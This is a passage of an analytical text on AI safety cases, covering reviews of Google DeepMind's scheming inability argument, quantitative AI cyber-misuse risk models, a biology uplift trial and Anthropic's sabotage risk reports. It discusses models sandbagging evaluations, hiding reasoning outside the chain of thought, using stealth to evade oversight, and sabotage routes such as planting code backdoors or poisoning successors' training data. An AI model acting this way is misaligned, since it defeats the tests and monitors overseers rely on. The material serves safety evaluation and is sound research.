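A few months later, the company used the same kind of challenges to test a stronger version of the model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that this version solved three of the eleven awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges. The testers left out a fifth stealth challenge because earlier models had solved it and they assumed this one could too. They concluded that the model had not reached the level of ability at which the company would want extra safeguards against scheming.

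### Two inability claims and one premise

The two inability claims are parallel lines, because the argument needs only one of them to be true. Both rely on the premise, however. Suppose the premise is 80% likely to be true and each inability claim is 90% likely. If the doubts about the two inability claims are independent of each other and of the premise, the argument holds with a probability of

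$$0.8 \times (1 - 0.1 \times 0.1) \approx 0.79$$

If the two doubts coincide, so that the claims are either both true or both false, the probability is

$$0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$$

In that case, the second set of tests adds nothing. Either way, better tests can't raise the result above 80%, because they provide no evidence about the premise.

This treats the premise as all or nothing, but it has two halves. The stealth line needs only the claim that severe harm requires stealth, and the awareness line needs only the claim that it requires situational awareness. Suppose each half is 90% likely and all the doubts are independent. Each line then holds with a probability of 81%, and at least one of them holds with a probability of

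$$1 - 0.19^2 \approx 0.96$$

The argument is therefore much stronger if an error in one half of the premise doesn't affect the other. A route to severe harm that requires neither ability would make both halves false.

The reviewers dislike the either-or structure because they think one ability might be enough on its own, for example if a user tells the model what it would otherwise have to work out for itself. They recommend that Google DeepMind show that the model lacks both abilities. The argument would then need only a weaker premise, that severe harm requires at least one of them. If this premise were 95% likely, the argument would hold with a probability of about 77% if the doubts about the two inability claims were independent, and about 86% if they coincided. Overlapping doubts now raise the probability because both inability claims must be true for the argument to hold. On these invented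 numbers, the stricter version does about as well as the original when the doubts are independent, and much better when both test suites have the same weakness.

### How the reviewers worked

The six reviewers spent about four person-months on the project in total, each working about one day a week for three months. Google DeepMind clarified what it meant by the top-level claim before the review started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers otherwise worked from published documents.

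The reviewers read the paper separately and recorded their doubts before discussing it, to avoid groupthink. They then checked the logic, looked up the works it cited, listed ways an AI model inside Google could do severe harm, and wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case doesn't justify its conclusion. They set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. This is a recognised way to counter the authors' confirmation bias, but it also makes the review closer to an argument against deployment than a balanced assessment.

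The reviewers had trouble establishing what the claim covered. Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so they defined it as a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. The safety case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean Google DeepMind or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products that billions of people use. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on a deployment or had only meant it as research.

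The outside reviewers applied the standards for a deployment decision, which is arguably harsh for a research paper. But Google DeepMind had cited the safety case in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so readers had some reason to think it supported a real decision.

### What the test results confirm

To weigh the test results, the reviewers used confirmation theory. They asked how much more likely the evidence would be if a claim were true than if it were false. For a failed test, this comparison is the ratio

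$$\frac{P(\text{model fails} \mid \text{it lacks the ability})}{P(\text{model fails} \mid \text{it has the ability})}$$

Suppose a model without the ability fails a test 95% of the time and a model with it fails 10% of the time. Failure is then 9.5 times as likely if the model lacks the ability, so someone who was 50% confident that it does should become about 90% confident after seeing it fail. If the test is so narrow that a model with the ability would still fail half the time, the ratio drops to 1.9 and the same result raises confidence to only about 66%.

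Barrett, Bloomfield and the other reviewers separated three questions. Proxy validity is whether the tasks measure the ability they stand in for. Test performance is whether the model really did badly on them. Transfer is whether the result supports a claim about the model in deployment. They answered in words, on a scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation:

| Question | Stealth | Situational awareness |
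|---|---|---|
| Do the tasks measure the ability? | Moderate confirmation | Weak confirmation |
| Did the model do badly on them? | Moderate confirmation | Moderate confirmation |
| Does it lack the ability in deployment? | Weak confirmation | Weak confirmation |

The outside review's central finding is that the stealth results moderately confirm that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show top human-level stealth on the tasks Google DeepMind designed, but only weakly confirm that it lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment. Similarly, the review found that the awareness results moderately confirm that current models don't reliably show the specific behaviours the tests measure, and weakly confirm that they lack basic situational awareness in deployment.

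The reviewers thought only two of the five stealth challenges meaningfully supported Google DeepMind's claim. A model could fail a third simply because it plans badly. The model did about as well as people on the other two, which the reviewers counted as weak evidence against the claim, though one of those challenges measures persuasion more than stealth.

The reviewers criticized the awareness tests more strongly. Nine of the eleven check whether the model notices that it has to change a setting in a file before it can finish a task, so the reviewers counted only about three different tests. This overlap weakens the combined evidence. Suppose each failure has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favor of inability. If the tests are independent, the ratios multiply, so eleven failures give a combined ratio of about 86, which raises 50% confidence to 99%. Three failures give about 3.4, which raises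 it only to 77%. Treating the eleven tests as separate evidence repeats the mistake of assuming that separately written programs fail independently.

The case was weakest on whether its test results transfer to deployment. The tests cover a single session, whereas a deployed model may have a memory, access to company documents and tools that other people have set up. The outside reviewers diagrammed a deployed system with eleven components, including the staff who approve its work, and wrote that Google DeepMind had tested only one, the language model. That slightly overstates the gap, since the company also gave the model software that let it reason and reflect over several steps. But it didn't test the model with the memory, permissions and human reviewers it would have in deployment.

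The reviewers declined to publish numbers for any of this because they thought the probabilities would be too subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and more precise arithmetic wouldn't resolve the main disagreements, which were about proxy validity and transfer. The two who did the weighing found it a useful discipline but said its outputs were "not directly useful". Withholding the numbers was sensible, but without them another reader can't tell whether "weak confirmation" means a ratio of 1.2 or 3, which a decision-maker would want to know.

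### Could the model have failed on purpose?

Sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose, is a problem for any inability argument, and especially for one about scheming, because a scheming model that recognised a stealth test would have a good reason to fail it. The tests record only what the model did, so they can't distinguish a model that lacks situational awareness from one that has it and chose not to act on it. An inability argument needs an upper bound on ability, but a score gives only a lower bound when the model may be sandbagging.

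Sandbagging would also be a common cause of error, because the same model could fail both test suites on purpose. In the example above, if half of the 10% doubt about each inability claim comes from sandbagging that would make both claims false, the probability that the argument holds falls from 79% to about 76%. The drop looks small only because the premise accounts for most of the doubt about the argument.

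Phuong and colleagues acknowledged the problem, but the reviewers complain that they then treated the results as reliable, without using any technique to counter sandbagging or estimating how it would change the conclusion. The reviewers also fault the safety case for lacking "proof" that the model wasn't sandbagging, which is too much to ask because no method can currently provide it. Their first complaint is fair, since testers could have tried harder to draw out hidden abilities or looked for signs of them inside the model.

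Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't seem very likely to have sandbagged. To fail a test strategically, a model has to recognise the test and hide what it is doing, and these are roughly the abilities being tested. Google DeepMind found that the model often couldn't reason its way to a credible plan. It also did as well as people on two of the stealth challenges, which a model trying to look incapable of stealth would probably have avoided.

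This defence gets weaker as models improve. A model good enough at stealth would defeat the tests meant to detect it, so the reviewers say such tests will be useful only for a limited time. A model's failure on such a test is therefore better evidence when the model is weak than when it is strong, although the result matters more for strong models.

### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

The reviewers looked for historical cases that contradict the premise, particularly its underlying claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, and gave most attention to two. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. By one estimate, the losses in the UK alone were $2 billion or more. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code, sent more than four million orders to the market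 within 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

The CrowdStrike case is a counter-example to the claim as worded, because people working under a company's normal controls caused harm above the reviewers' threshold without stealth. One such case is enough to refute "cannot". Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, so it is not a counter-example by their definition. It does show how quickly a single bad change can do damage once a company has accepted it.

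Neither case refutes the narrower claim that a scheming model would need stealth. Both were accidents, and the engineers had nothing to hide, so the cases are poor evidence about how well ordinary controls stop someone who means harm. A saboteur has to get a change they know is harmful past reviewers who might ask about it, but they can also choose the change that will do the most damage. If ordinary controls let a disastrous change through by accident, it's hard to be confident that only the most skilled people could get one through on purpose.

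The reviewers also mention the French bank Société Générale, which lost about €4.9 billion in 2008 after a trader hid unauthorised positions. This may be the best example of the three, because the concealment was deliberate and the loss was well above the threshold. A defender of the premise could reply that a trader who fooled a large bank must have been unusually good at it, but if success alone makes someone top human-level, no example could refute the premise.

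The accidents matter more if the top-level claim is read as broadly as it is worded. Phuong and colleagues' text is mostly about scheming, but the claim in their diagram covers any severe harm from a misaligned model. The reviewers understood this breadth to be intentional, on the assumption that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model schemed. On that reading, it is fair to object that severe harm can occur without scheming. In one of the reviewers' scenarios, an engineer gives a coding agent too much access, a colleague approves a plausible change from the agent, and the change later causes a widespread outage. This requires neither stealth nor situational awareness, so it could happen even if both inability claims were true.

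The premise had little published support. The diagram cites "threat modelling and examples" for the claim about human oversight, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of analogy. For the claim about situational awareness, it cites expert consensus and names two works, one of which also discusses failures that don't require situational awareness.

### Google DeepMind's own doubts

The reviewers list twenty specific objections to the argument and mark half of them as already raised by Phuong and colleagues. Several concern the comparison with human staff. A model may work faster than its overseers can respond, have more opportunities to do harm than an employee, or have some other ability so far beyond human level that nobody understands what the model is doing. Companies may also supervise models less closely than people, because supervision costs money or because there is too much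 AI-written code to read.

The tests may also be too difficult or too specific, in which case a model could fail them and still manage something easier in real use. The scores might rise with better supporting software. Phuong and colleagues weren't sure that success or failure on the stealth challenges would generalise to sabotage of code or research. They had few human results to compare with and said readers should take these "with a pinch of salt". They also called their thresholds "somewhat arbitrary".

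Google DeepMind nevertheless expected the safety case to hold for the near future, including for the model's immediate successors within four months. The reviewers object that the company neither estimated the risk from these doubts nor explained why it was acceptable, which Assurance 2.0 requires for any residual doubt. The reviewers also wanted clear triggers for a new assessment. In practice, the company did better on this point than the safety case suggested, running a full set of tests on Deep Think because it differed so much from earlier versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

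The published review includes no reply from Google DeepMind to its criticisms. The company could easily address some of them by narrowing the top-level claim and defining severe harm, which would require no new tests. Gathering evidence about the premise would take more work.

### A borrowed safety case

Companies that build products from other firms' parts often rely on the suppliers' safety cases for those parts. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) tried this approach with the Gemini argument. Its main aim was to test a method for showing that decision-makers understand the systems they approve. Over 12 weeks, a team of four played the staff of RobotCorp, an imaginary company whose robots work alongside people in places such as car factories. RobotCorp wants to use a coding agent based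 on Gemini 2.5 to write software for its robots.

Google DeepMind had made its claim for use inside Google, with Google's oversight. The borrowed argument didn't fit RobotCorp, which would get the model but not the oversight. This mismatch had little to do with the test scores. It led Barrett and colleagues to suggest that the supposed inability argument was really a control argument, one that relies on safeguards around the model.

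The definition of harm was also wrong for the customer, RobotCorp, which wanted to rule out any death, more than one injury or a loss above $10 million. That dollar limit is a hundredth of the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, so a Gemini safety case could be correct and still allow an accident that RobotCorp would consider unacceptable. Knight Capital's loss, for example, was too small to count against the original claim but was 46 times RobotCorp's limit.

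The team first tried to keep the assumption that oversight works as well on AI models as on people, but withdrew it because it didn't specify anything measurable. They replaced it with a claim RobotCorp could test, which is that its checks catch at least a stated share of harmful changes planted by testers, without too many false alarms. The new claim assumes that the agent writes code at least as well as the company's best reviewer. It also requires that the checking tools don't share blind spots and that the agent didn't help write them.

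Barrett and colleagues kept the inability argument as one of three supports for the claim that scheming won't cause harm through the robots' software, alongside the code checks and physical limits on the robots that no software can override. They kept it only to build confidence, admitted that it was inconsistent to rely on an argument they considered flawed, and expect to remove it from any later version.

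RobotCorp's numbers show why losing it would matter little. The team wanted the probability of unacceptable harm over three months to be below 1 in 10,000, and allowed 1 in 40,000 for harm from scheming. Suppose the agent is certain to try something harmful. If the code checks and the physical limits fail independently, each can fail one time in 200:

$$\frac{1}{200} \times \frac{1}{200} = \frac{1}{40{,}000}$$

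Adding an inability argument that holds with a probability of 79%, as in the earlier example, reduces the risk only about fivefold, even if the doubts about it are independent of the doubts about the other two supports. That is useful, but an argument with such weak confirmation can't contribute much to a target of 1 in 40,000, so the other supports still have to provide nearly all of the reduction.

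The team split scheming into harm through the robots' software and harm through the company's other systems. It said it had not yet set the risk allowance for each, but it gave the software the full 1 in 40,000, which leaves nothing for the other systems. The team described the safety case as unfinished and had no evidence yet that any of the new controls worked.

In the end they changed the decision facing RobotCorp's head of product development from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for more work on the controls and the evidence. That outcome fairly reflects how much the case was missing, but it comes from a role-playing exercise that Barrett and Bloomfield also helped to run, so it doesn't independently confirm their review.

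Barrett and colleagues recommend that AI developers give customers safety cases written for them that state the conditions of use, as suppliers of railway and car components do. An inability argument that made no assumptions about oversight would be ideal for such a case. They doubt that this kind of argument will remain possible for the most capable models, and point to the stealth and situational awareness that OpenAI's agents showed in the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A developer could instead argue that its model is safe anywhere because it is aligned, but they know of none that does. Until one does, each customer has to design its own controls and show that they work.

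## From benchmark scores to expected harm: quantitative models of AI misuse

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, tried to calculate in dollars how much AI adds to cybercrime. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack. Steve Barrett worked on both papers. He also led the outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming case, in which the reviewers declined to put numbers on their doubts.

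A risk model of this kind describes a sequence of events, much like the fault trees and event trees in the 1975 reactor study. A safety case is an argument, and in the methodology paper Murray and colleagues suggest using the model's results as evidence in it, for example to support the claim that a developer has identified and estimated all the key hazards.

### A ransomware gang without AI

Each of the nine scenarios combines an attacker, a target and a method. They range from an amateur who sends phishing emails to a state that steals missile designs. The researchers favoured attacks that have been common in the past and kept only those where they expected AI to make a difference, so the results don't represent cyberattacks in general.

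For each scenario, they multiply four factors to get the expected harm per year: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The scenario they publish in most detail concerns gangs of about ten people who break into companies with 75 to 250 employees, copy their data, encrypt their systems and demand a ransom. Without help from AI, the best guesses give

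$$10 \times 200 \times 0.064 \times \$0.8\text{ million} \approx \$102\text{ million}$$

The ten gangs come from a chain of their own. Murray and colleagues start with about 200 gangs of the right size. They assume that 40% of these attack companies of this size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of the remainder get in through a software flaw:

$$200 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 \times 0.29 \approx 9$$

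The percentages come from separate industry reports, some of which disagree widely about how many gangs do both. Multiplying them also assumes that a gang's choice of target is independent of its methods. The researchers allow for a true number from one to 40. They had three rough estimates of attempts per year, 150, 350 and 400, and chose 200.

The 6.4% chance of success comes from splitting an attack into steps, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. The gang gets in 60% of the time, runs its code 50% of the time, gains higher privileges 70% of the time, spreads through the network 65% of the time and disables the company's systems 80% of the time. Multiplying these probabilities gives about 10.9%, and four other steps bring the result down to 6.4%. Each figure assumes that the previous step succeeded, so the multiplication is valid even if the steps aren't independent,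 as long as a step can succeed only if every earlier one has.

The researchers checked the ransom part of the baseline against a published estimate that ransoms totaled $813 million worldwide in 2024. Their figures imply that the ten gangs collect about $20 million a year, which would put the worldwide total at about $600 million if everyone in the business earned at the same rate. The two totals are reassuringly close, but ransoms make up only a fifth of the harm in this scenario, and the comparison relies on a guess that about 3,000 people work in the business.

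### From a score to a capability

The calculation uses two benchmarks to account for AI. Cybench consists of capture-the-flag challenges like those in the cyber template. In BountyBench, the AI system has to find, exploit or fix real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards.

The risk models use the hardest task that a system can solve, rather than using its percentage score directly, and assume that the system can also solve every easier task. Cybench has a rough measure of a task's difficulty, the time the fastest human team took to solve it. BountyBench has no such measure, so Murray and colleagues had language models rank its 47 tasks by difficulty, and a cybersecurity expert checked part of the ranking.

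The best BountyBench system the researchers knew of had found the flaws in five tasks, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 by difficulty. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including 15 would take the sum past 113, so the researchers treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those, along with three much harder ones. The researchers admit that the procedure is imperfect. This case also shows how badly the assumption of a single order of difficulty can fit a real system, and the cyber template relied on the same assumption.

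Some parts of an attack have no suitable benchmark. The researchers used Cybench for ransom negotiations because some of its tasks involve cryptography, and better encryption might give the gang more leverage. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, which is most of what phishing requires.

### Who estimates the uplift

No data connect a benchmark task to a gang's chance of breaking into a company, so someone has to estimate how much a system that can solve the task would help the gang. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For the ransomware scenario, each expert had to estimate ten factors at each of five levels of AI capability, for a total of 50 estimates. With each estimate, they also gave the lowest and highest plausible values and their confidence that the true value lay between them. The experts then discussed their answers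 online and gave a second set.

That took too much time to repeat for the other scenarios, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

The chain therefore contains very little measurement of AI:

| Link | Basis |
|---|---|
| Which benchmark tasks a system solves | Measured |
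| How difficult the BountyBench tasks are | Judged, mostly by language models |
| Number of gangs, attempts and success rates without AI | Judged from industry reports and court cases |
| Damage per attack without AI | Surveys of victims, with judgement about which figures to use |
| How solving a task changes each factor | Judged by experts or by Claude |

### The network and the sampling

Murray and colleagues combine the estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect uncertain quantities. Each quantity has a probability distribution that depends only on the quantities with arrows leading into it. Here, arrows run from the benchmark tasks to the steps of the attack and the other factors, and from those to the total harm. An analyst can estimate the effect of a better AI system by changing the benchmark task and recalculating the rest.

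The researchers turn each estimate into a curve. For a quantity such as the number of gangs, they use a PERT distribution, which has a lowest value $a$, a most likely value $m$ and a highest value $b$. Its mean is

$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

Monte Carlo sampling then combines the curves through repeated random draws, as in the 1975 reactor study. For each draw, the computer picks one expert at random and takes a value for every factor from that expert's curves. The published table for Claude is based on 100,000 draws.

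Using only one expert per draw matters because an expert who thinks AI helps a great deal with one step will often think the same about the others. Mixing answers from different experts would hide this tendency.

A small example shows why. Suppose AI raises each of four factors, and the estimate for each is an uplift of about 1.4, with a 90% range from 1 to 2. To keep the arithmetic simple, take 1.4 as the square root of 2 and assume a log-normal distribution, so that the range extends by the same multiple on either side. The middle estimate for the total is then

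$$\sqrt{2}^{\,4} = 4$$

If the errors in the four estimates are independent, some will be too high and others too low, and they partly cancel out. On a logarithmic scale, the range for the total is $\sqrt{4} = 2$ times as wide as the range for one factor. More generally, if each pair of errors has a correlation of $\rho$, the range for $n$ factors is wider by a factor of

$$\sqrt{n + n(n-1)\rho}$$

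The four factors then give these results:

| Errors in the four estimates | 90% range for total uplift | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2 to 8 | 4.4 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 1.3 to 12 | 5.0 |
| Identical | 1 to 16 | 5.7 |

Someone could be fairly sure that AI at least doubles the harm if the errors are independent, but if they are identical, the range includes the possibility that AI has no effect. Shared errors also raise the mean, because the very high totals pull it up more than the very low ones pull it down.

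Sampling one expert at a time captures errors that an individual makes throughout, but not errors that the whole panel shares. If everyone overestimates how well benchmark skills carry over to real attacks, and this inflates each of the four uplifts by 20%, the total is about twice as high as it should be ($1.2^4 \approx 2.07$), yet the range around it would look no different. Five specialists played by the same language model seem particularly likely to share mistakes, as do the fifty copies of GPT-4o-mini that rated the cyber template's defeaters.

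### Results and their ranges

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected harm was higher with the AI systems of October 2025 than without AI. It rose further with a hypothetical system that could reliably solve every task in both benchmarks. The October 2025 systems made the biggest difference to phishing by amateurs. Claude's explanations sensibly mentioned personalised emails and research on victims, but neither benchmark measures these skills, so this uplift depends very little on the benchmark scores.

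The published table of Claude's estimates for the ransomware scenario gives an idea of the uncertainty:

| Quantity | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an attack succeeds, AI of October 2025 | 0.4% | 1.6% | 15.1% |
| Chance that an attack succeeds, benchmarks fully solved | 1.3% | 4.4% | 17.6% |
| Yearly harm, AI of October 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1,749 million |
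| Yearly harm, benchmarks fully solved | $30 million | $196 million | $2,910 million |

The top of the range for yearly harm with the October 2025 systems is about 200 times the bottom. The $103 million figure is the peak of a simulated distribution, while the $102 million baseline is a simple product of best guesses, so their closeness does not show that AI adds nothing. The two methods can give very different results from the same estimates. For example, multiplying Claude's most likely values for the nine uncertain steps gives a success rate of about 11%, but the most likely simulated rate is 1.6%, because several of the steps have long tails towards failure.

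The most likely harm roughly doubles between October 2025 systems and fully solved benchmarks, which is much less than the 200-fold range in the estimates. Some of that range comes from uncertainty that applies at every level of AI capability, such as how many gangs exist. If there are 20 gangs instead of ten, harm doubles at both levels and the ratio between them stays the same. The uplift could therefore be less uncertain than the harm itself. The published charts don't show whether it is, because they divide the range of harm with AI by a single average for harm without it, which mixes uncertainty about the uplift with this shared uncertainty.

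The researchers tested how much the distribution of total harm would change if they knew one factor exactly. The number of attackers, the number of attempts, the success rate and the damage all contributed to the uncertainty to a similar degree. No single factor accounted for the uplift across the scenarios, although the number of attempts was never the largest contributor.

For ransomware attacks on large companies and espionage by top state agencies, the October 2025 systems appeared to reduce harm. Claude's explanation was that unreliable AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. That is possible, but Murray and colleagues found another cause, which is that Claude often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. For example, a baseline with a lowest value of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a highest value of 60 has a PERT mean of 16.8. If an estimator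 keeps the most likely value at 10 but gives a range from 5 to 20, the mean falls to 10.8. The estimated harm drops by 36% without any judgment that AI makes attackers less effective.

### Where the experts and Claude disagreed

The researchers could compare Claude's estimates with the experts' only on the ransomware scenario. Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates compounds these differences. If Claude's figures for gangs, attempts and damage were each half of the experts', its total would be an eighth of theirs. In the full calculation, the experts' estimated increase in harm was sometimes more than ten times Claude's.

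Nobody knows whether Claude's estimates or the human experts' are closer to the truth. Claude's five specialists agreed with each other more than the humans did, but that may only be because they all came from the same model. Claude also sometimes predicted less uplift from a system that could solve harder tasks, although it was told that the system could solve all the easier ones too. The human experts made odd judgements as well. One gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of capability.

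The experts' distribution had such a long upper tail that the mean was above the 75th percentile of the simulated values. Expected harm therefore depends largely on outcomes that the experts consider unlikely, which are the hardest for people to estimate. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such extremes separately in future.

They advise against using the numbers for decisions but hope that publishing them will help experts find out exactly where they disagree, which the study is well suited to do. The methodology paper is more ambitious. In it, Murray and colleagues accept that it is difficult to reach a high-confidence conclusion from many uncertain parts, but believe that ranges and Monte Carlo sampling make it possible. Sampling can carry the uncertainty through the calculation correctly, but it can't reduce it. On Claude's figures, the upper limit on harm from the October 2025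 systems at 95% confidence is $1.7 billion, 17 times the most likely value, and that limit depends on Claude's ranges being right.

The total also leaves out improvements in defence, which would lower it, and new kinds of attack, which would raise it. The cyber template also left out new kinds of attack.

### Adding safeguards

The nine models assume that attackers can use all of an AI system's capabilities. Murray and colleagues suggest that a later version could include, as a multiplier, the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access. They left this factor out because people could still bypass the safeguards on even the most advanced systems.

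Clymer and colleagues' 2025 example safety case for misuse safeguards feeds the results of safeguard tests into an uplift model. Its conclusion holds only if the tests reflect what real attackers would manage and the model correctly predicts what they would do with the access they gain.

A simple version of this arithmetic shows how an error in the tests would carry over. Suppose a type of attack causes $100 million of harm a year without AI and would cause $400 million if every attacker had unrestricted access. If the safeguards stop 90% of attackers from getting access, and those attackers carry on as before, the expected harm is

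$$100 + 0.1 \times 300 = \$130\text{ million}$$

If the safeguards stopped 90% in testing but stop only 70% in real use, the harm is $190 million, and the part due to AI is three times what it would be at 90%.

Attackers also share what they learn. Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody publishes a method that works for everyone, instead of one attacker in ten getting through. The expected harm is still $130 million, but the actual harm will be either $100 million or $400 million. Reporting only the expected value would hide this difference. Attackers who can't get past the safeguards may also switch to a model that anyone can download, in which case the safeguards reduce total harm by less than they reduce harm from the developer's own system.

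### A laboratory test of uplift

The weakest part of these models is the judgement about how much an AI system helps a person do something difficult. In biology, researchers have measured this help directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus as a stand-in.

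All participants could use the internet. About half could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. Frontier models at the time already outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge, protocol development and troubleshooting, and the researchers had chosen these models for their scores on such benchmarks.

The main question was how many people would complete the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) did so. With only nine successes, this difference is weak evidence of any effect. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

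AI appeared to help more with individual tasks than with the whole sequence. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group was ahead on 21. The exception was completing the DNA assembly, where the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. When every step is required, a step that few people complete limits how much help with the other steps can raise the overall success rate.

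To make better use of the data, the researchers fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. It estimates that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. Someone building a risk model might be tempted to multiply that figure across the three core tasks:

$$1.42^3 \approx 2.9$$

But in the same statistical model, the estimated uplift for the whole sequence is only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. AI helps more with some tasks than others, and people who are good at one are often good at the others, so the separate gains don't multiply. Researchers planned this pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which is a reason to treat it as a rough guide.

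The trial also tested expert forecasts, which the cyber models depend on. Subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. If the true rate with AI had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. The forecast for the group without AI did better, since a true rate of 12% would produce five or fewer successes about 9% of the time. The forecasters clearly overestimated how many novices would succeed with AI, although the trial's interval doesn't quite exclude their prediction that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25. This shows that a panel can be very wrong about a result nobody has measured before, but a single forecast in a different field doesn't show that the cyber experts' estimates are also too high.

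Benchmarks may overstate how much AI helps novices, because experts write the questions, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Laboratory work also takes manual skill, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Of the participants with AI, 40% never uploaded a picture to it, so people with more practice might get more out of the same models, though participants who used AI more did no better at cell culture.

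Even this trial doesn't cover the whole path to harm. Participants didn't have to buy equipment or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of carrying one project through. Estimating how many deaths could result also requires an estimate of how many people would want to cause them. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues describe work by Luca Righetti, who was also a senior member of the trial team, and John Halstead. Righetti and Halstead estimate, for instance, how much the risk of an epidemic would rise if AI enabled an extra ten in every hundred science undergraduates to make a dangerous pathogen. The trial's results correspond very roughly to a change of between nine fewer and six more successes per hundred people, so an increase of ten looks unlikely for these participants, tasks and models.

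The models dated from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial was also too small for the success rates it found, with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. To have a 90% chance of detecting an increase in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a new trial would need about 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as the original. It would also take months to run and analyse, while developers kept releasing new models. Murray and colleagues rely on benchmarks partly for this reason, since trials can only test systems that already exist. A developer could combine benchmarks and trials by having experts predict each trial's result from benchmark scores, then using the errors in those predictions to correct the experts' later estimates.

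## Anthropic's risk reports and their outside reviews

Anthropic publishes risk reports on its Claude models. The reports combine evidence from tests, audits, experience and safeguards into a risk rating such as "very low" or "low". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has reviewed several of the reports. Its reviewers have mostly agreed with the ratings but disputed some of the reasoning.

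### The pilot report of 2025

Anthropic published its first risk report in October 2025, as practice for obligations that might later arise under its safety policy. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk of sabotage by the company's deployed models to be very low but not fully negligible. Sabotage here means misaligned actions a model takes on its own that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. The report was based mainly on evidence up to 20 August 2025 (Anthropic, 2025).

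The argument covers nine pathways to catastrophe, such as a model planting backdoors in code or poisoning the training data of its successors. For each, Anthropic lists the factors that reduce the risk and estimates their strength. It argues that three factors reduce the risk on every pathway: Claude Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, it can't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and it is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one interaction to the next.

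A large risk on any one of the nine pathways would defeat the conclusion. Small risks also add up, so nine pathways at 0.1% each could give a total of 0.9%. The three general claims are more like separate reasons to accept the conclusion. A model with no dangerous goals has little reason to sabotage anything, and a model that can't manage complex tasks would probably fail if it tried.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes unusually good access. The reviewers had the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and samples of raw data, and they interviewed key employees. They agreed with the overall verdict, all nine pathway assessments and the first of the three general claims, but only "mostly" agreed with the other two claims.

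METR's main objection concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Anthropic argued that a model planning something complex would reveal its plan there. METR replied that simple misaligned reasoning, including the thought that it is being tested, might never appear in writing, especially if training has put pressure on what the model writes. The reviewers thought Opus 4 could in theory do a good deal of such "instinctual" reasoning unnoticed, which made Anthropic's conclusions about the model's goals and about monitoring it seem overconfident. They still considered this unlikely, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

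The reviewers also complained that Anthropic hadn't made clear how much each kind of evidence counted, or which results would have changed the conclusion. The company fixed some problems during the review, so the published argument is one the reviewers had already helped to improve. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and seventeen minor ones, and the final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones.

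### METR's reviews in 2026

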